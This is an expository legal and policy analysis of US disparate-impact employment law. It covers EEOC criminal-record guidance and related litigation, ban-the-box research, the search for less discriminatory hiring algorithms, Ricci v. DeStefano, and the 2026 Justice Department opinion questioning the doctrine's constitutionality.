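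The commissioners adopted the guidance by four votes to one. The law firm Taft's *EEOC Updates Policy Regarding Employer Use of Background Checks* quotes Commissioner Stuart Ishimaru as saying it contained "nothing new" as policy. Constance Barker, who voted against it, thought it exceeded the EEOC's authority by placing obligations on employers that Title VII does not. Employers had reason to pay attention, since Pepsi had agreed that January to pay $3.13 million to settle an EEOC claim about criminal records (Fliegel, Hartstein and Mora 2012, *EEOC Issues Updated Criminal Record Guidance*).

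### Kaplan, Freeman and the missing race data

The EEOC did worse when employers contested its claims. It sued Kaplan, a for-profit education company, over credit checks on applicants for jobs with access to money or to students' financial information. Kaplan had introduced the checks after some employees stole payments meant for students. The EEOC argued that the checks disproportionately screened out Black applicants, but Kaplan and its credit-checking vendor did not record applicants' race, so the agency had to determine it itself.

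In *EEOC v. Kaplan Higher Education Corp.*, the EEOC obtained driver's licence photographs from state motor vehicle departments. Its expert, the industrial psychologist Kevin Murphy, had five people look at each photograph and choose a race. If four of the five agreed, he used their answer. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his evidence. Nobody had tested the method or measured its error rate, and the raters had no relevant expertise. The EEOC itself told employers to identify an employee's race by eye only if the employee declined to state it.

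Murphy's sample was also unrepresentative. Of its 1,090 applicants, 23.8% had failed the credit check, compared with 13.3% of the full pool of 4,670. This could exaggerate or conceal a racial gap, depending on how the extra people who failed came to be included. Judge Raymond Kethledge called the approach "a homemade methodology" and pointed out that the EEOC ran credit checks for 84 of its own 97 types of job. The agency's use of credit checks was embarrassing but had no bearing on whether Kaplan's checks had a disparate impact.

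In *EEOC v. Freeman* the expert was again Murphy, and this time the main problem was his data. Freeman, which organises trade shows and conventions, ran criminal checks on most applicants and credit checks for some jobs. The company had given the EEOC records of these checks, but Murphy left out applicants from about half of its branch offices and nearly all applicants from the later years of the dispute. He also counted some people twice and recorded the wrong race or result for others. When Freeman's expert pointed out the mistakes, Murphy submitted a revised report that contained new ones.

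Judge Roger Titus ruled for Freeman in 2013, finding a "mind-boggling" number of errors in Murphy's data. He also refused to accept national figures as a substitute, because people who apply to Freeman may differ from the general population and its rules did not exclude everyone with a record. He faulted the EEOC for challenging the background checks as a whole without showing which of their criteria caused a disparity. The appeals court in Richmond affirmed in 2015, relying only on the errors. One of its judges, G. Steven Agee, wrote separately to criticise the EEOC for continuing to rely on Murphy. Titus later ordered the agency to pay Freeman about $939,000 in legal fees.

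The breadth of the hiring rule helps explain why *Green* and *Freeman* seem to differ on population data. Missouri Pacific, the employer in *Green*, rejected people for any conviction at any time, so general conviction figures roughly showed whom its rule would exclude. The court also had figures for actual applicants. When a rule is narrower, the employer's own records matter more.

Neither Kaplan nor Freeman had to prove that its checks were job related, because both cases ended at the first step. The rulings are therefore poor evidence that credit checks are lawful. They show how an employer that records no data on race can make the first step harder for a plaintiff, even though the Uniform Guidelines call for such records. Other employers settled claims over criminal record checks. BMW agreed to pay $1.6 million in 2015, and the retailer Dollar General agreed to pay $6 million in 2019.

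### Texas v. EEOC

Texas challenged the 2012 guidance itself. Some state agencies, by law or policy, did not hire people with felony convictions for certain jobs, and a rejected applicant had filed a charge with the EEOC. Texas argued in its complaint that Title VII let the EEOC issue only procedural regulations, but that the EEOC had used the guidance to direct employers to change how they hired and its own staff to act against employers that did not.

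The federal appeals court in New Orleans agreed in *Texas v. EEOC* (2019). The EEOC had described the guidance as advice, but the court found that it bound the agency's staff to one method of analysis and set out how employers could avoid liability. That made it a substantive rule, which the EEOC had no power to issue. The court barred the EEOC and the Attorney General from enforcing the guidance against Texas or treating it as binding.

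Texas had also asked for a declaration that it could lawfully exclude all felons from the jobs in question. The trial judge refused because such a ban could shut out people whose offences had nothing to do with the work. The guidance stayed in place elsewhere, and applicants in Texas could still sue under Title VII.

### Sheetz

In April 2024 the EEOC sued Sheetz, a chain of more than 700 convenience stores, over its criminal record checks. The case rested on the share of applicants in each racial group whom Sheetz allegedly denied jobs after the check, and the EEOC did not accuse the company of a racial motive. The ratios below assume a denial rate of 8% for white applicants, though the EEOC alleged only that the rate was below 8%.

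| Group | Alleged denial rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.5% | 0.93 |
| Multiracial | 13.5% | 0.94 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 13% | 0.95 |
| White | Under 8% | |

As in *Green*, all the ratios are well above four fifths, but for a chain this size the differences would easily be statistically significant, at least for the larger groups. The figures also came from the employer's own hiring, so the case looked stronger at the first step than *Freeman* had.

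No court tested the figures at trial. In June 2025 the EEOC asked to drop the case, citing an executive order that required agencies to stop pursuing disparate-impact liability. Kenni Miller, a Black applicant whom Sheetz had rejected, asked to join the suit so that it could continue without the agency.

### What employers do when they cannot see a record

In the 2012 guidance the EEOC recommended that employers leave questions about convictions off the application form. Many states and cities have required this through "ban the box" laws, named after the box that applicants tick if they have a record. These laws usually let the employer check for a record after an interview or a job offer. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black applicants in particular, but an employer who wants to avoid people with records, and can no longer see who has one, may guess from race.

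Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested the effect of ban-the-box laws in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place's law took effect in 2015. They sent the applications in pairs, one under a typically Black name and one under a typically white name, and randomly varied whether each applicant had a felony conviction. Employers that had never asked about records served as a comparison, since the laws did not require them to change their forms.

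When job applications asked about criminal convictions, applicants without a conviction got 63% more callbacks than applicants with one. Before ban-the-box laws took effect, white applicants to employers that asked the question got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After those employers removed the question, the gap grew to 43%.

Employers who accurately guessed how common records are in each group would not produce a gap that large. Suppose 1 in 3 Black applicants and 1 in 17 white applicants had a record, as in the EEOC's prison projections, and employers treated every applicant as having the average risk for their group. If applicants without a record get 63% more callbacks than those with one, white applicants would get about 12% more callbacks than Black applicants. Combined with the original gap, the difference would be about 20%, less than half of what Agan and Starr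 found. Agan and Starr also concluded that employers were exaggerating the real difference in conviction rates.

An employer who assumes that a Black applicant has a criminal record commits disparate treatment, just as Los Angeles did when its pension plan treated each woman as an average woman. But an applicant who never gets a callback has little chance of proving it. When job applications asked about criminal records, an applicant could at least challenge a written rule and ask the employer to justify it.

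*The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020), by Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen, looked for the same effect in employment surveys and estimated that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2024), by Anne Burton and David Wasser, corrected the coding of some laws. After that correction, the smaller of the two surveys gave a similar estimate, but the larger one no longer showed a clear effect. The evidence for a fall in employment is therefore weaker than the evidence for a change in callbacks.

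The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for these laws, replied in 2016 that the studies had found racial discrimination by employers, and that the remedy was to enforce Title VII, not restore the box. It also objected that the research had not examined whether people with records got more jobs. Later findings on that question are mixed. Terry-Ann Craigie found in *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (2020) that the laws raised the chance of public employment for people with convictions by about 30%. Evan Rose found in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* (2021) that Seattle's law, which covered private employers, had almost no effect. One explanation is that private employers ran the check later and rejected the same people.

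Removing credit history may similarly hurt Black applicants. In *Deleting a Signal*, Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson found that state bans on employers' credit checks lowered the rate at which Black job seekers found work by about 3 percentage points. They attributed this mainly to employers' other screening methods, such as interviews, which they estimated to be less accurate for Black applicants. Even if credit reports screen out more Black applicants than white ones, the methods that replace them could be worse for Black applicants. None of this research covers the targeted screens in the EEOC's guidance, under which the employer still sees the record and is asked to consider what it shows about the applicant.

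### The rescission of October 2026

The EEOC voted two to one to rescind the guidance on October 28, 2026, with Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal dissenting. The White House budget office had shown on October 6 that it had received a draft final rule to that effect, according to Littler's *EEOC Preparing to Repeal Guidance on Use of Arrest and Criminal Records* (2026). Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) is dated October 8 because the trade publication HR Dive first published the report that day, then updated it with the result on October 30.

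The rescission took effect immediately. In the EEOC's announcement, its chair, Andrea Lucas, said it reaffirmed the agency's commitment to enforce Title VII consistently with the Constitution and "the limits Congress placed on the EEOC's authority." The first reason, the Constitution, presumably refers to the doubts about disparate impact that the Justice Department had set out in June. The second, the limits on the agency's authority, is essentially the objection that Barker made in 2012 and the New Orleans court accepted in 2019. Neither reason depends on evidence about whether former offenders make worse employees.

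Lucas also denied that the rescission lets employers screen however they like. It does not require them to drop lawful practices they adopted because of the guidance, so the delivery company can keep its targeted screen. It also does not revive the 1987 and 1990 statements, so the EEOC apparently has no general policy on criminal records for the first time in almost 40 years.

JustLeadershipUSA (2026), an organisation founded and led by formerly incarcerated people, objected that the EEOC had abandoned simple questions about what the offence was, how long ago it happened and whether it matters for the job. It also stressed that rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII, and that many state and city laws still require case-by-case decisions. An employer in St. Louis that rejects everyone with a conviction still has to contend with *Green*. An employer in Philadelphia can rely on *El*,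 though that case also suggests that applicants should bring expert evidence when they challenge such a policy.

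## Less discriminatory alternatives and the limits on correcting a disparity

An employer that proves its practice is job related can still lose if workers show that another practice would serve its needs with a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it. The Supreme Court introduced this third step almost in passing in *Albemarle* (1975), where the employer's tests had already failed for lack of proper validation. Until then, some lower courts had treated alternatives as part of the employer's defence. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trace that approach to *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.*, in which an appeals court required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative would work as well with less racial impact. In 1991 Congress put the burden of proving an alternative on workers.

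### How good and how cheap the alternative must be

The statute defines an alternative only by reference to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, which was unclear. In *Watson*, a year earlier, Justice O'Connor wrote that cost and other burdens help determine whether an alternative is "equally as effective" as the employer's practice, but she spoke for only four justices. A majority adopted her view in *Wards Cove*, which was decided on June 5, 1989, one day after the statute's cutoff.

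Black and colleagues infer from Congress's rejection of *Wards Cove* that an alternative need not perform identically to the employer's criterion and can cost somewhat more. Several lower courts have nevertheless required alternatives to be "equally effective" or "equally valid," while the EEOC suggested in 2023 that "comparably effective" was enough.

Suppose a road test would identify good drivers as well as the diploma rule does, but would cost the delivery company $100 per applicant. Under *Lorillard*, extra administrative expense does not excuse a discriminatory practice. Under O'Connor's reading, the company could argue that the expense makes the road test a worse option. The Supreme Court has never said how much extra expense would justify rejecting an alternative.

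### The hair tests in Boston

In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016), the First Circuit returned to the dispute over the Boston police department's hair tests for cocaine. It had already found the disparity large enough and now considered the remaining two steps. The plaintiffs were eight officers, a cadet and a 911 operator, all Black, who had tested positive but denied using cocaine. Nine had lost a job or a job offer, and one had served an unpaid suspension. Their experts testified that the test could not always tell whether a person had taken cocaine or had picked it up on their hair from their surroundings, and that Black hair absorbs and retains more of the drug, especially after certain cosmetic treatments.

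The city still won on the second step without a trial. More than 98% of the people tested had negative results, which nobody disputed, so the test helped the department build a drug-free force even if some positive results were wrong. A state commission had overturned most of the dismissals because a positive hair test did not by itself prove drug use. The judges saw no conflict with their ruling because the commission was deciding a different question, whether the city had just cause to fire particular people.

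For the third step, the plaintiffs proposed that the department keep the hair test but give anyone who failed it a series of random urine tests, and discipline only those who also failed a urine test. With urine tests alone, the department would have had to test thousands of officers constantly, because these tests detect cocaine for about two days, compared with up to 90 for hair tests. But it already relied on urine tests for individual officers who had failed the hair test and admitted drug use. They could return after a 45-day suspension and rehabilitation if they agreed to three years of random urine tests. A jury could therefore find that the proposal met the department's needs at no material extra cost.

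The city objected that the plaintiffs had no large statistical study of the proposal's effects, but the court replied that they did not need one if the smaller disparity followed from arithmetic. About 13 of every 1,000 Black officers and 3 of every 1,000 white officers fail the hair test. If urine tests then cleared six of the 13 and none of the three, the Black failure rate would drop from 1.3% to 0.7% and the white rate would stay at 0.3%. The smaller gap depends on the jury believing that the hair test wrongly accused some Black officers.

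### What it means to refuse

Title VII also requires that the employer "refuses" to adopt the alternative. The First Circuit rejected the reading that the employer must have known the alternative was just as good and less discriminatory, because workers would then practically have to prove intentional discrimination, which disparate impact does not require. But the court was unsure whether someone must propose the alternative or whether it is enough that the employer could have chosen it. Because the parties had barely argued the point, it followed Seventh Circuit decisions "by default (rather than by decision)." Under those decisions, the test is whether the alternative was available and the employer had an opportunity to adopt it.

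The plaintiffs' only evidence that the combined test was available was a 2003 affidavit in which their expert, Dr. Kidwell, suggested it. The department had tested hair since 1999, but only the plaintiffs it selected for dismissal or suspension after receiving the affidavit could still win. The court sent their claims back for trial. A worker who loses a job before anyone thinks of an alternative may have no claim at this step, even if the alternative later seems obvious.

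Besides the problem of timing, workers have to predict the effects of a practice that the employer has never tried, usually with less data than the employer has. In the Boston sergeants' case, *Lopez*, the court rejected proposals that would have been expensive and might not have reduced the disparity. Cases also reach this step only after the employer has persuaded the judge that its practice is useful.

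It is harder to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists when the employer uses a statistical model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker who challenges software that screens applications and video interviews. To produce a better model, she would need computing power and training data that she cannot afford. If she asks for the employer's data or the model itself, the developer can claim that both are trade secrets.

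### Two equally accurate models

A hiring model can make it easier for an employer to find less discriminatory alternatives. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants, 500 from each of two groups, and 150 people in each group would do well in the job. The employer trains two models, each of which selects 200 people.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 130 of 500 (26%) | 110 of 500 (22%) |
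| Selected from group B | 70 of 500 (14%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Selected people who would do well | 91 + 49 = 140 | 77 + 63 = 140 |
| Correct predictions | 780 of 1,000 | 780 of 1,000 |

Both models select 60 applicants who would do badly and reject 160 who would do well. But the first selects 91 of the 150 good applicants in group A and only 49 of the 150 in group B, while the second selects 77 and 63. An employer that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either model, and may never train the second.

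Training a hiring model usually involves arbitrary choices, such as which records it learns from and the random number that starts the process. Different choices can produce equally accurate models that select different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) concludes that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate and less discriminatory one "almost always exists."

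### When a better model exists

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out the limit. They measure a model's usefulness, U, as the share of good applicants it selects minus λ times the share of bad applicants it selects, where λ reflects how costly a bad choice is. A rule that selects both groups at equal rates and is at least as useful as the employer's model exists if, and only if, the employer's model scores no higher than

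U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of applicants who would succeed and fail. The shares of each group who would succeed are b₁ and b₂, where b₁ is the higher share.

In the driving certificate example, each group has 100 applicants, of whom 56 in group A and 44 in group B would succeed. With λ = 1, U* is 1 − 0.12, or 0.88. The certificate selects 80% of the good drivers and 20% of the bad ones, so it scores 0.60. Because this is below U*, some rule could treat the groups equally and be at least as useful. Only a nearly perfect selection method would leave no such alternative.

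This proof assumes that the employer knows in advance who would succeed. It shows that a less discriminatory alternative can exist, but it does not produce one that an employer could use. Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But an employer with full information about the population can efficiently find a model as close to the least discriminatory one as it likes. An employer that never looked for a less discriminatory model could hardly defend itself by saying that the least discriminatory one is hard to find.

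### Whether the improvement lasts

A plaintiff with enough data can almost always build a model that looks better on existing records. The model could memorise which past applicants succeeded, score perfectly on those records, and then select everyone in a second set of records so that no disparity appears, yet be useless for hiring. Developers normally detect this by testing a model on data they set aside, but a court may have no unused data left. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that a court ask whether an alternative is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller disparity.

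A related problem arises when an employer picks at random between two models that looked identical during development, and a year of real applicants then shows that the other model would have been fairer. Using those applicants' data to find the employer liable would punish it for something it could not have known, but it would make little sense to ignore the data when deciding what the employer must do next year. Laufer and colleagues leave courts to choose between protecting employers from hindsight and using the new data to reduce the disparity.

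They also tested a simple search, in which a developer trains 100 similar models, picks the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, and checks it on another. On Adult, a public dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000, the chosen model's gap on new data was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average model's, depending on the method. Two of the four searches also made the model more useful, and one made it significantly less useful. On a much smaller dataset about German borrowers, where the original gap was tiny, no search produced a significant improvement.

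These gains are smaller than the eight-point reduction in the example above. A search may also reject the model that turns out to be fairest. On the Adult dataset, the chosen model had the smallest gap on new data between 30% and 73% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against treating every rejected model as evidence of bad faith.

### When to stop looking

Critics of these searches object that an employer could keep training models forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a stopping rule. If training one more model costs c and each unit of reduction in the gap is worth b, the developer can stop once the expected reduction from another model falls below c/b. The method calculates an upper limit on that expected reduction by multiplying the highest plausible chance of an improvement by the largest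 possible improvement.

After an employer has tried 100 models, the chance that the next one will have a smaller measured gap than the best so far is at most about 7%, with 95% confidence. If the best gap so far is four percentage points, the expected reduction from trying another model is therefore at most 0.3 points. An employer could show a court this calculation as evidence that it had searched enough for a less discriminatory alternative.

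Hays and colleagues trained about four million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The most and least discriminatory models often differed by about 20% in disparity, but usually by less than 5% in accuracy. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. Renting the computing power would have cost about $165. But they trained on samples of 3,000 records, and they expect models trained on the much larger datasets common in industry to vary less. Their method also covers only repeats of one training process, so it cannot rule out that different data or a structured interview would work better.

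Cen and colleagues derive a formula that a worker could use to challenge an employer's model. It gives the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that a model of a given size can achieve, and the worker can fit it by training as few as seven small models. If the employer's large model falls well short of that limit, better ones probably exist. The worker would still need some of the training data and an estimate of the size of the employer's model, and Cen and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data. Liability under Title VII also depends on whether the employer refused to adopt an alternative, so a court might want to see an actual model.

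### Who should do the searching

Black and colleagues want employers to prove, as part of business necessity, that they made a reasonable search for alternatives before using a model. They argue that a model is hardly "necessary" if the employer could easily have found an equally good one with less disparate impact. Employers are already supposed to look for alternatives when they validate a test under the Uniform Guidelines, and in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006) an appeals court made this part of the employer's burden. But Congress made alternatives a separate step, in which workers have the burden of proof. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes the duty to search as established by legal scholars, but no court had addressed it when Black and colleagues wrote.

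The online lender Upstart let an independent monitor examine its lending model, and the monitor found that it approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants. The monitor tried different combinations of inputs and settings and found several alternatives with smaller gaps, whose performance fell within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own measure. Upstart refused to adopt that approach, saying it would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models." Although Upstart had cooperated fully, the two sides could not agree on what counts as equally good performance. The work had taken most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model in the meantime.

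### Ricci v. DeStefano

An employer that finds a disparity cannot always correct it, because the correction may itself be disparate treatment. New Haven, Connecticut, learned this after giving promotion exams to 118 firefighters in 2003. It had paid a testing company $100,000 to study the work of lieutenants and captains, then write the exams. The company surveyed a disproportionate number of minority firefighters to keep the exams from accidentally favouring white candidates. The union's contract required the written exam to count for 60% of the score and the oral exam for 40%.

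| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the lieutenant exam | 25 of 43 (58.1%) | 6 of 19 (31.6%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Impact ratio, lieutenant | | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Eligible for the 8 lieutenant vacancies | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the captain exam | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| Impact ratio, captain | | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Eligible for the 7 captain vacancies | 7 | 0 | 2 |

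Few people were eligible because the city's charter required it to fill each vacancy from the top three scorers. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, told the city's Civil Service Board that he had studied 8 to 13 hours a day and paid a neighbour to read the books onto tape. After five meetings the board split two to two, so the results did not take effect and nobody was promoted. Ricci, 16 other white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

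The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the New Haven firefighters by five votes to four in 2009. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the city had rejected the test results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white." A trial judge had found no racial discrimination because the city discarded everyone's results. Kennedy thought the judge had considered only the city's aim of avoiding a lawsuit and ignored what the city did to achieve it.

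The majority held that an employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Kennedy rejected the firefighters' stricter rule, under which the employer must actually be violating the law, because he thought it would keep employers that wanted to comply from acting. He also rejected the city's looser rule, which required only good faith, because he thought it would encourage quotas.

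In New Haven, Black candidates' pass rates were well below four-fifths of white candidates' rates, and nobody disputed that this disparity was enough for the first step of a lawsuit. But with so few candidates, the difference was only 1.9 standard deviations on the lieutenant exam and 1.3 on the captain exam. The majority held that a disparity alone is far from a strong basis for believing the city would be liable, because it would be liable only if the exams were not job related or if it had refused an "equally valid" alternative that was less discriminatory. The exams were based on careful job analyses, and the city had never asked for the testing company's report on their validity.

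The city's proposed alternatives failed too. Counting the written exam for 30% and the oral exam for 70% would have let the city consider two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain, but it had no evidence that this weighting was as valid as the one it used. Rounding scores to whole numbers and treating equal scores as ties, known as banding, would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible, but adopting it after seeing the results would have been illegal. A rival test designer had recommended simulated job tasks, but he also called the exams "reasonably good" and suggested using the results.

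Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the dissenters, would have required only good cause to believe that the exams could not survive a challenge. Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority but wrote separately about whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional.

The majority left employers more freedom before they give a test. Title VII lets them consider how to make the test fair to people of every race while they are designing it. Once candidates know the criteria and have taken the test, they can legitimately expect the employer not to change the outcome because of race.

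### The ban on adjusting scores

Banding after the fact would have violated section 703(l) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991. That section forbids employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs, or otherwise changing how applicants do on an employment-related test because of race, sex or another trait that Title VII protects. Congress was responding to race norming, in which government employment offices reported how each applicant had scored compared with others of the same race, so two people with the same number of right answers could receive different scores.

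An employer using the first model above could select 100 people from each group by setting a lower cut-off for group B. It would then reject some people in group A solely because of race, even though they had scored higher than people it accepted from group B. If the model's score counts as the result of an employment-related test, section 703(l) forbids these separate cut-offs, even if the employer has a strong basis for fearing a lawsuit.

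### Corrections from least to most risky

| Correction | Does an applicant's race affect their own score? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a feature before using the model | No | Low, especially if the feature predicts nothing |
| Train several models and choose one with a smaller disparity | No | Probably low before use, higher after scoring applicants |
| Use race in training but not in scoring | No, though it shapes the model | Disputed |
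| Set a different cut-off for each group | The score is the same, but the pass mark differs | Section 703(l) forbids it |

Dropping the ten-mile limit at the delivery company should be safe, since distance has nothing to do with driving ability. Choosing the second model over the first is harder to classify. The second model selects 20 fewer people from group A, and some of those who lose out could say that the employer chose it because of race.

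Black and colleagues answer that no decision about an individual depends on that person's race, because the employer applies the same model to everyone. They contrast this with the admissions policies that the Supreme Court struck down in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), where race could be the deciding factor for a particular applicant. That decision also rested on the Equal Protection Clause, which does not apply directly to private employers.

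Their first argument is less secure after *Ricci*, since New Haven also treated every candidate's results alike and still lost. The *Ricci* opinion's discussion of test design supports them better, but that support depends on when the employer chooses its model. An employer that compares models on old data before scoring any applicants resembles a city designing an exam, but one that scores this year's applicants and then switches models because of the racial results looks much more like New Haven.

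A developer can use race or sex during training in at least two ways. The first removes a proxy without aiming at any particular result. The employer that found wrestling useful for predicting good reviews could put sex back into the training data, so that the model no longer uses wrestling as a stand-in for being male, and then score every applicant as if they were the same sex. The second penalises the model during training whenever it selects the groups at different rates. Even Black and colleagues accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

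Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, expect courts to treat many fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action," because courts have demanded individual consideration and rejected numerical weights for race, regardless of the purpose. The Partnership on AI likewise compares a model that adjusts for a protected trait to a point system. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, finds no clear answer in the law on whether an employer may let a promotion model use race to counteract the disparity the model would otherwise produce.

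Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that calling every such technique affirmative action wrongly assumes that it discriminates against white people and needs a special justification. That assumption makes sense only if the model was neutral before anyone considered race, but a model reflects its designers' choices from the start. The argument is strongest for the wrestling model, because removing the credit for wrestling takes away an advantage that never measured men's work. It is weaker when a developer keeps adjusting a valid model until the selection rates match.

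Ho and Xiang look for a justification in government contracting cases, where courts have allowed explicit racial remedies for an institution's own past discrimination. *Affirmative Algorithms*, FinRegLab's summary of their paper, notes that the adjustment must then match the institution's responsibility for that history. Those cases would do little to help an employer whose model merely reproduces inequality from elsewhere, such as the schools that left fewer Black applicants with diplomas.

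## Whether liability without intent is constitutional

In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court held that New Haven had violated Title VII by throwing out its exam results, but left open whether the Constitution permits disparate-impact liability. In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional "as currently interpreted and applied," particularly by the EEOC. OLC answered on June 9 that they are not.

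OLC concluded that the EEOC has misread the 1991 provisions, not that they are void. It reasoned that liability for effects pushes employers to make decisions based on race, and that the government may not compel or encourage them to do so. The Supreme Court had just narrowed the Voting Rights Act on similar grounds, so OLC reads Title VII to reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

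### Whether the doctrine pushes employers to decide by race

The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that the Equal Protection Clause does not itself forbid neutral rules with unequal effects. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) objects instead to what employers do to avoid liability for those effects. An employer that finds a racial gap in its results can keep its requirement and risk a lawsuit, or change the outcome because of race, as New Haven did.

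This account comes from Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, where he described disparate-impact law as putting "a racial thumb on the scales." Scalia reasoned that if the federal government may not discriminate by race, it may not require employers to do so either. OLC adds an argument from law professor Gail Heriot's 2020 article, *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*. In her view, if nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, an employer can feel safe only when its numbers balance across groups.

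Heriot has a point about large employers, where the difference between pass rates of 20% and 18% can be statistically significant. But "presumptively illegal" means only that the employer must justify the requirement. A company with a sound study of its test can do this without much difficulty, but it is hard for a company with 40 drivers and no means of running a study.

Critics deny that OLC has shown any coercion. Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson make this objection in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The EEO Leaders, a group of former EEOC officials that includes former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, make the same objection in a July 1 statement, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarised in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance; Former Agency Leaders Call DOJ's Disparate Impact Opinion*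 (2026).

OLC's main example is *Ricci*, which shows that an employer may give in to the pressure. But New Haven lost because it gave in, which gives later employers a reason not to. OLC replies that the city acted on race even though it faced no real liability for its exams, and that this shows how strong the incentive is. OLC cites no measurement of how often employers respond to a gap by balancing their numbers and how often they instead drop a useless requirement or look for a better test.

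Whether dropping a requirement is a racial decision may matter more than how often employers do it. Suppose the delivery company drops its diploma rule after learning that 90% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants meet it. Everyone then faces the same rule, and white applicants without diplomas benefit too. *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026), from the National Women's Law Center, makes the same argument about credit checks. OLC maintains that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites, among other authorities, Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's 2024 refusal to hear a case about admissions to a selective Virginia high school.

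OLC's own version of the doctrine has the same difficulty. An employer would still be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. To comply, the employer would have to compare the two practices' results by race and switch because of what it found.

### What the government may not encourage

OLC's next premise is that the government may not "compel or encourage" racial discrimination by others, a phrase from *Adickes v. S.H. Kress & Co.* (1970), a case about a Mississippi lunch counter. Hardly anyone disputes the principle. It applies most directly to the EEOC's 1979 affirmative action guidelines, which allowed employers to adopt "goals and timetables" that recognise race, and is harder to apply to a rule that hiring criteria must be job related. Under section 703(j), Title VII does not require employers to give a group preferential treatment because of a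 statistical imbalance. OLC cites that section against the affirmative action guidelines, but the section also weakens the charge that disparate-impact law is a "racial-proportionality mandate."

OLC cites a warning from the Supreme Court in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas non-profit had challenged how Texas distributed tax credits for low-income housing. The Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but said that liability based "solely on a showing of a statistical disparity" might raise serious constitutional questions. It therefore required a robust causal link between the policy and the disparity, and told courts to give defendants leeway to explain their policies.

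The constitutional question depends heavily on whether liability rests solely on statistics. Under Title VII it does not, because the employer can always defend its practice as job related. OLC's own account of the law describes that defence, yet OLC accuses the EEOC of contemplating liability for "disproportionately adverse effects alone." Kim and Johnson call this a mischaracterisation. OLC's stronger argument is that a defence is a weak safeguard if it is too expensive to prove. Even so, the justices who warned about liability without safeguards also upheld disparate-impact claims.

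In a brief in that case, Heriot and Kirsanow, then members of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, went further than OLC does now. They argued that Congress had passed the 1991 provisions to give minorities and women an economic benefit, and that courts should therefore apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which the provisions would probably fail.

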